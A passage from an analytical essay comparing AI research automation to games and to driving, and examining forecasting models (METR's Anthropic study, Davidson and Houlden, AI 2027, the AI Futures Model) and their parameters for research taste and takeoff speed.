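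There are also good reasons to doubt the 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than they should.

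Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but a company can also increase other inputs by hiring more people or running more experiments, so the two analyses don't necessarily conflict.

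Neither games nor driving predicts how much AI should speed up a whole field, but driving differs from research in when AI becomes useful. A taxi that still needs a driver saves no labour, so self-driving taxis were worth little until the driver could leave. According to METR, Anthropic's research has sped up mainly because people use AI as an assistant. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Research can therefore speed up considerably long before AI can work unsupervised.

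### How one system can produce both patterns

A research project has many steps that an agent can check and redo if they fail, and a smaller number of decisions that it can't check, such as whether to abandon an approach. Suppose a project has ten of these decisions, and one bad decision is enough to ruin it. If the agent gets each decision right 70% of the time, its chance of success is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

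This agent would look like a superhuman engineer in tests of the individual steps, but it would fail almost every time if given the whole project. Better coding wouldn't help, because the steps already succeed. If the agent made each of the ten decisions with 90% accuracy, the project would succeed 35% of the time, and 95% accuracy would raise that to 60%. If a person makes the decisions, the agent can already do the rest of the work.

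The numbers are invented, and real decisions aren't independent, since the agents in the NeurIPS experiment kept making the same kind of mistake. But the model explains how Claude could speed up training code 52-fold but still fail to write an acceptable paper. It also suggests that a long period with no successful autonomous projects could end quickly.

Anthropic has some evidence that these decisions are improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

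These were moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If *q* is the share of moments when people choose badly, a model with these two success rates wins 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of the time, which reaches 50% only when *q* is about 0.68. Claude would therefore make better decisions than the researchers overall only if they chose badly about two times in three, which seems unlikely.

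Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to close this gap much as it did in mathematics. According to noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics that AI is good at, where great persistence uncovers many easy discoveries. Agents do persist when a score shows they are making progress, as in Anthropic's training-code test. Without a score, the agents in the NeurIPS experiment gave up on their best ideas within hours and left much of their budget unspent.

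An AI reviewer that could recognise good research might supply the missing score. The reviewers in the experiment identified many of the right problems, and developers could train agents to satisfy such reviewers. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. If AI reviewers prove accurate, more of AI research will start to resemble a game.

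The table gives the comparison that each result favours. The ratings of strength are judgments, and they allow for who did the measuring.

| Result | Who measured it | Comparison it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts lead RE-Bench at 32 hours in 2024, but later agents match experts on long scored tasks | Outside groups | Games | Moderately, because the tasks differ |
| Speedup of training code rises from 3 to 52 times | Anthropic | Games | Strongly, for tasks with a reliable score |
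| Alignment agents recover 97% of the gap | Anthropic | Games on small models, driving on transfer to large ones | Moderately for games, weakly for driving |
| Weaker models often find good solutions but are inconsistent | Li and colleagues | Games if a laboratory can pick the best attempt, otherwise driving | Moderately |
| Agents do all the engineering, but experts reject both papers | Kirgis and colleagues | Driving on the need for supervision, but not on its cause | Moderately, from two papers |
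| Share of research that Claude leads rises from under 1% to 26% | Anthropic | Games on speed, driving on supervision | Weakly |
| Unaided success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubles in seven months | OpenAI | Games on speed | Moderately |
| 80% horizon at OpenAI stays near 15 minutes | Naam, from OpenAI's data | Driving | Weakly on speed, moderately on supervision |
| Anthropic's progress runs at 1.9 times its earlier rate | METR, with much of the evidence removed | Neither | Not applicable |

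## How forecasting models choose a reference domain

To predict a date, a forecaster has to turn these comparisons into numbers. Models of AI progress do this with parameters that nobody can measure directly, such as how much more capable AI must become before it can do all of AI research. Modellers estimate these parameters from something that has already happened, so every such model relies on a reference domain, whether or not its makers use that term.

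### From brains to lists of tasks

The earliest models used the human brain as their reference. The AI Futures Project recounts how Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted AI's progress from that. In 1988 Moravec predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted AGI for the late 2020s.

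Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI with similar abilities. From trends in computing and algorithms, she estimated a median date of 2050 for reaching that target. But people use the same brain to play chess and to drive, so its computing power gives no reason to expect the automation of AI research to follow the pace of chess rather than driving.

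Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) also used brain-based estimates of the compute needed for full automation, but added a parameter for how automation spreads across tasks. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all of them than AI that can do 20%. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

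Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. A 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross, and a 100-million-fold gap would take eight, or less if AI speeds up the research along the way. A forecaster should choose a narrow gap if they expect AI to master research as quickly as it mastered contest mathematics, and a wide one if they expect a long tail of difficult tasks, as in driving.

With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected. With newer data, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

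### What research has bought so far

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) took another approach, looking at how quickly software became more efficient in several fields of computing as research effort grew. Their key parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort so far doubles.

Once AI does all the research, more efficient software allows more research to be done on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last, but AI supplies that effort twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates.

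In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. When *r* is 0.4, each takes 2.8 times as long, and when *r* is 3.6, each takes 0.61 times as long. They think software progress will first jump to about eight times its 2020–2024 pace, and they give about a 60% chance that it then accelerates.

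This method has the advantage of not relying on AI research resembling chess or driving. But people did the research in those records, so modellers have to guess how AI researchers would differ. Davidson and Houlden adjust for shortages of computing power and for AI becoming cleverer as well as more efficient. They also use the human brain to estimate how far progress could go. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ calculations, they think efficiency could improve about 10,000-fold before AI learns as efficiently as a person, and could keep improving after that.

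### A decade of game-playing programs

The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* relied more on judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland began with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the job of a company's best programmer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They asked how long people would take to get from there to a superhuman researcher without AI help or more training compute. They considered four possibilities.

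| What the step requires | Probability | Time for people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing, because the coder is already a good enough researcher | 15% | none |
| New training tasks that need no more computing power | 25% | 2 years |
| New training tasks that need much more computing power | 30% | about 5 years |
| New scientific ideas | 30% | about 5 years |

They summarised this as a 15% chance of no delay and otherwise a median delay of four years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years.

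The second row of the table resembles contest mathematics, where developers mainly had to build suitable problems for a method they already had. The last row resembles chess before AlphaZero. Kokotajlo and Lifland's precedent for that row was the progress from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which they put at about a decade. (It was closer to five years, since EfficientZero came out in 2021.)

An earlier starting point would have given a slower precedent. NeuroChess learned from game results in 1995, and AlphaZero mastered chess 22 years later, in 2017. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a period when researchers already had deep learning and powerful chips. This seems reasonable for a forecast about today's AI, but it assumes that no method as basic as deep learning is still missing.

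The choice matters less than it might seem, because the forecast also assumes that AI speeds up the work. A superhuman coder makes software progress 5 times as fast, and a superhuman researcher makes it 25 times as fast. If the speedup grows steadily from 5 to 25 along the way, the step takes about a tenth as long as it would take people alone:

| Precedent for the step | Time for people alone | Time with AI's help |
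|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's median | 4 years | 5 months |
| NeuroChess to AlphaZero | 22 years | 2.2 years |
| Chess programs from beginner to champion | 49 years | 4.9 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gave a median of 0.3 years, partly because it includes the 15% chance of no delay. Even the slowest precedent in the table gives less than five years, if the assumed speedups are right.

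There was no precedent for progress beyond the superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people working without AI help would need 19 years to reach an AI vastly better than any human researcher, then 95 more to reach one far better than people at everything. Their 80% interval for the last step ran from 2.4 years to a million years. According to the AI Futures Project, some of these later estimates used a rate of diminishing returns the forecasters had worked out backwards from their first step. An error in the comparison with game-playing programs would therefore affect those estimates too.

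*AI 2027* didn't derive its story from these calculations. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team did the timelines and takeoff forecasts fairly late, when changing the dates in the story would have been a lot of work. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but he describes the forecasts mainly as an explanation of the team's reasoning.

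### Replacing the precedent with the human range

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which uses different reference domains for coding and for research taste.

For coding, the modellers use METR's software tasks. They extrapolate the growth of AI's time horizon on these tasks and guess what horizon AI would need to replace all the human coders at a leading AI company, a milestone they call the automated coder. Together, these give the effective compute that the milestone requires.

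For research taste, they looked at how quickly AI had crossed the human range on "a variety of metrics". The list of metrics is in the model's documentation rather than their announcement. They assume that, as effective compute grows, taste will improve at a similar rate.

The new method gave a much less explosive result than *AI 2027*, in which each doubling of research speed took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. With the new model's median settings, research taste alone makes each doubling take about 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

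The modellers attribute most of this change to their new estimate of how quickly taste improves. Changing the reference domain was therefore enough to turn a forecast of accelerating progress into one where, at the median, taste alone can't sustain the acceleration.

Takeoff can still be fast in the new model, because companies keep adding chips and AI gets better at coding. With Lifland's settings, the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) is 26% within one year and 43% within three. He used his judgment to raise these to 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the possibility that companies will switch to research that needs less computing power.

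### When does progress accelerate?

The model's central equation describes how software improves:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−b)

*S* is software efficiency, and *R* is research effort, which is taste multiplied by the experiments a company can run. *b* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.3, after each doubling of efficiency researchers need 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as much effort to keep progress at the same percentage rate.

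Suppose the company has a fixed number of chips and can't run any more experiments. Effective compute then grows only when software improves. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Taste, and therefore *R*, grows in proportion to S^m. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *S* gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt)/S ∝ S^(m−b)

If *m* is larger than *b*, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, so growth accelerates. If *m* is smaller, growth slows. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(b−m) times as long as the one before.

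The reference domain determines *m*. In the AI Futures Project's distribution, the human range spans 3.1 standard deviations and a 3.7-fold difference in taste, or 1.89 doublings. *m* is therefore 1.89 divided by the number of doublings of effective compute AI needs to cross this range. The next table uses an illustrative *b* of 0.3.

| Doublings of effective compute to cross the range | m | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
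|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 6.3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 1.18 |

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 2.2 years in the first row and 9.1 years in the third. In the first row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about two and a half years, which can't happen because software would reach some limit first. The AI Futures Model includes such a limit.

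The modellers' median settings are 0.315 for *b* and 0.248 for *m*, so AI crosses the range in about 7.6 doublings, or a 200-fold increase in effective compute. Taste alone would make progress accelerate only if AI crossed the range in fewer than six doublings. At the median settings, each doubling of software efficiency instead takes about 5% longer than the last. The modellers' figure of 20% is for doublings in the speed of research, each of which requires about four doublings of efficiency.

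With these settings, the feedback would need to be only about 1.3 times stronger to sustain itself, while Naam estimated five to ten times. The difference may be partly because Naam used current data, whereas the AI Futures Project describes research that AI has fully automated.

The condition also leaves out gains from extra labour. The AI Futures Project expects better coding to help less and less as experiment compute runs short. But if labour can easily replace compute, the feedback is stronger than an estimate based on taste alone.

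### Which human range?

Chess gives a slow answer. At 30 to 60 rating points for each doubling of hardware, going from an average player to the best takes the equivalent of 23 to 46 doublings. (This is computing power used to play the game, so it is only a rough guide to training compute.)

Recent contests and exams give a faster rate. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that ten times as much effective compute improves an AI by a bit more than one standard deviation within a human profession. He compared OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 on Codeforces and the AIME mathematics contest. Each successive model was about one standard deviation better, and OpenAI had said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. At that rate, crossing 3.1 standard deviations takes about ten doublings of effective compute.

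A reader objected that the tenfold increase probably covered only reinforcement learning. If o3 split its training compute equally between reinforcement learning and earlier training, and o1 used a tenth as much for reinforcement learning, total training compute rose only 1.8-fold. Crossing the range would then take fewer than three doublings.

TasteVal comes closer to measuring taste because it compared how well models and human experts chose experiments. The AI Futures modellers estimate that effective compute grew 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, over about 29 months, or one doubling every 2.2 months. If that rate continued in 2026, we can convert TasteVal's trends into values of *m*. The table again uses a *b* of 0.3.

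| Evidence | Doublings to cross the range | m | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, average player to champion | 23 to 46 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 1.16 to 1.20 |
| TasteVal, final scores | 13 | 0.15 | 1.11 |
| Contests, if total compute rose tenfold | 10 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| Contests, if total compute rose 1.8-fold | 2.7 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| TasteVal, computing time needed to match experts | 2.6 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

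Two rows use the same contest results and two others use the same taste test, but the rows in each pair lead to opposite conclusions about whether progress accelerates. The best available evidence therefore can't settle the question, and the AI Futures Project's 38% seems to reflect that uncertainty fairly.

The choice of metrics could also bias a forecast. Modellers can measure how quickly AI crossed the range of human performance only in fields where it has done so or come close, which excludes the fields where progress is slowest. Many of the remaining fields can be scored automatically. Epoch AI points out that labs deliberately improved AI at programming and mathematics, where automatic scoring makes training easier. Research taste has no comparable score, so forecasts based on these fields may overestimate how quickly it will improve.

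The model may also be biased in the other direction, because laboratories hadn't yet put much effort into training taste when it came out. Progress could speed up once they do. TasteVal's faster trend began only in December 2025.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

The other side of the condition, *b*, is no easier to measure. In the model's equation, if research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, *b* is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of efficiency. If effort doubles every year, for example, *b* is 0.63 when efficiency triples every year and 0.30 when it grows tenfold.

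Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how quickly software reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. They range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. If effort doubles every year, *b* is 7.3 at the lowest estimate and 0.12 at the highest. Epoch AI thinks "several times per year" is as precise as the evidence allows.

These errors partly cancel out. If software improved faster than modellers think, *b* is lower, which makes acceleration more likely. But AI would also have needed more doublings of effective compute to cross the human range, so *m* is lower too.

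### Objections and replies

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Readers still objected to how many settings there were and how hard it was to find all the equations in one place. The modellers replied that they had tested which settings matter and put the five most important on the main page of the model's website, where anyone can change them.

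Another complaint was about the time horizon an AI must reach to count as an automated coder. It isn't clear what it means for AI to complete a task that takes a person many years, and one critic called horizons of three or 125 years complete overkill. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years is too high and uses a lower figure himself. A defender of high thresholds replied that they allow for employees' unwritten knowledge of their company's work, which METR's tests leave out.

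The dates also depend on the shape of the trend. The modellers expect each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If growth is exponential instead, and Kokotajlo's other settings stay the same, the forecast date for the automated coder is five years later, in 2034. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently, the exponential forecast is 2030.

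One reader argued that the infinite horizon describes how METR's measure behaves at high levels of ability, not how soon AI will reach them, so it should bring the date forward less than it does. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is itself direct evidence that AI can replace coders. His reply is reasonable if the tasks represent a coder's job well, but METR's tasks best represent the part of the job that is easy to check.

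Other critics thought the recent growth was temporary. They argued that laboratories could increase reinforcement learning enormously at little cost because it began as a tiny part of training, and that they can't do this again. Kokotajlo largely agreed and expected growth to slow. Lifland had allowed for a slowdown by assuming a doubling time of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend.

Objections about taste above the human level are harder to answer. If three standard deviations of taste make a researcher 3.7 times as productive, nine would make an AI about 50 times as productive. Nobody knows whether ideas that much better exist. The modellers reply that they eventually cap taste and that the pattern fits their small survey, but the survey covered only human researchers.

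The model's history is another reason for caution. The *AI 2027* version forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new version, with median settings, forecasts one in December 2031. About two of the five years came from lowering AI's expected contribution to research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old version did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it had a bug. Another year came from including experiment compute, which the old version left out. The modellers say that such changes to the model moved their forecast more than any new data did.

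### What changed in 2026

In February, METR responded to the AI Futures Model with a much simpler one. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out time horizons and doesn't separate coding from research taste. Its reference domain is AI research itself, since it extends current trends in compute, algorithms and automation. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032.

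Most of its simulations show AI becoming between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035, with research output 300 to 3,000 times higher. The author describes the assumptions as deliberately conservative and concludes that AI could become extremely powerful even without full coding automation or superhuman taste. If so, the arrival date of such AI depends less on how fast taste improves than the AI Futures Model suggests.

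A model with no separate parameter for research taste can't be used to forecast what happens if taste lags behind. It treats automation as one smooth trend, but in the evidence so far, agents have done all the engineering for a project and then made poor decisions about it. If AI automates 99% of the work and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole gets at most 100 times faster. Raising output 300 times would require automating more than 99% or adding computing power.

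The AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier in its first quarterly update of 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. These dates concern coding, so they don't show how quickly taste will improve afterwards.

METR's study of Anthropic offers an early test of both versions. According to Lifland, the *AI 2027* scenario had AI making software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. With his median settings, the newer model gave only 1.1 times for December 2025. METR's findings suggest AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast from October 2025. That estimate is uncertain and measures something slightly different over a longer period, but it is closer to the older forecast. The corrected model may have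 underestimated AI's early help with research, even if it is better built.

Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding than extrapolate time horizons. If researchers had measured this speedup every six months, he could estimate when every engineer would work ten times as fast. That would remove one uncertain comparison from the model, although he would still have to predict when AI's research taste improves.

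### Forecasts that don't use a model

Most experts don't base their forecasts on a single explicit model, so it is hard to tell which earlier field they have in mind. For example, in a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for automating every human occupation, even though these sound like nearly the same event. The results also differed when respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a given year instead of the year at which it reached a given probability.

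Other groups expect AGI much sooner. In December 2025, combined forecasts from the websites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and the most optimistic statements from Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to 2027 or 2028. The companies know more about their own systems, but they have a commercial interest in sounding confident.

Forecasts of AI research acceleration itself are rarer. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch answered Kokotajlo and Lifland's question about how long it would take to go from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. Their combined median was 0.55 years, with a range from zero to 2.1. That is nearly twice the simulation's 0.3 years, but both imply a very fast step. The question assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027, which makes a fast next step seem more natural.

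Davidson and Houlden's model, which uses past returns to research, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*. The two teams started from different evidence, so the comparison is a better check than if they had shared the same assumptions. It suggests that the *AI 2027* takeoff was possible but faster than we would expect from past software research.
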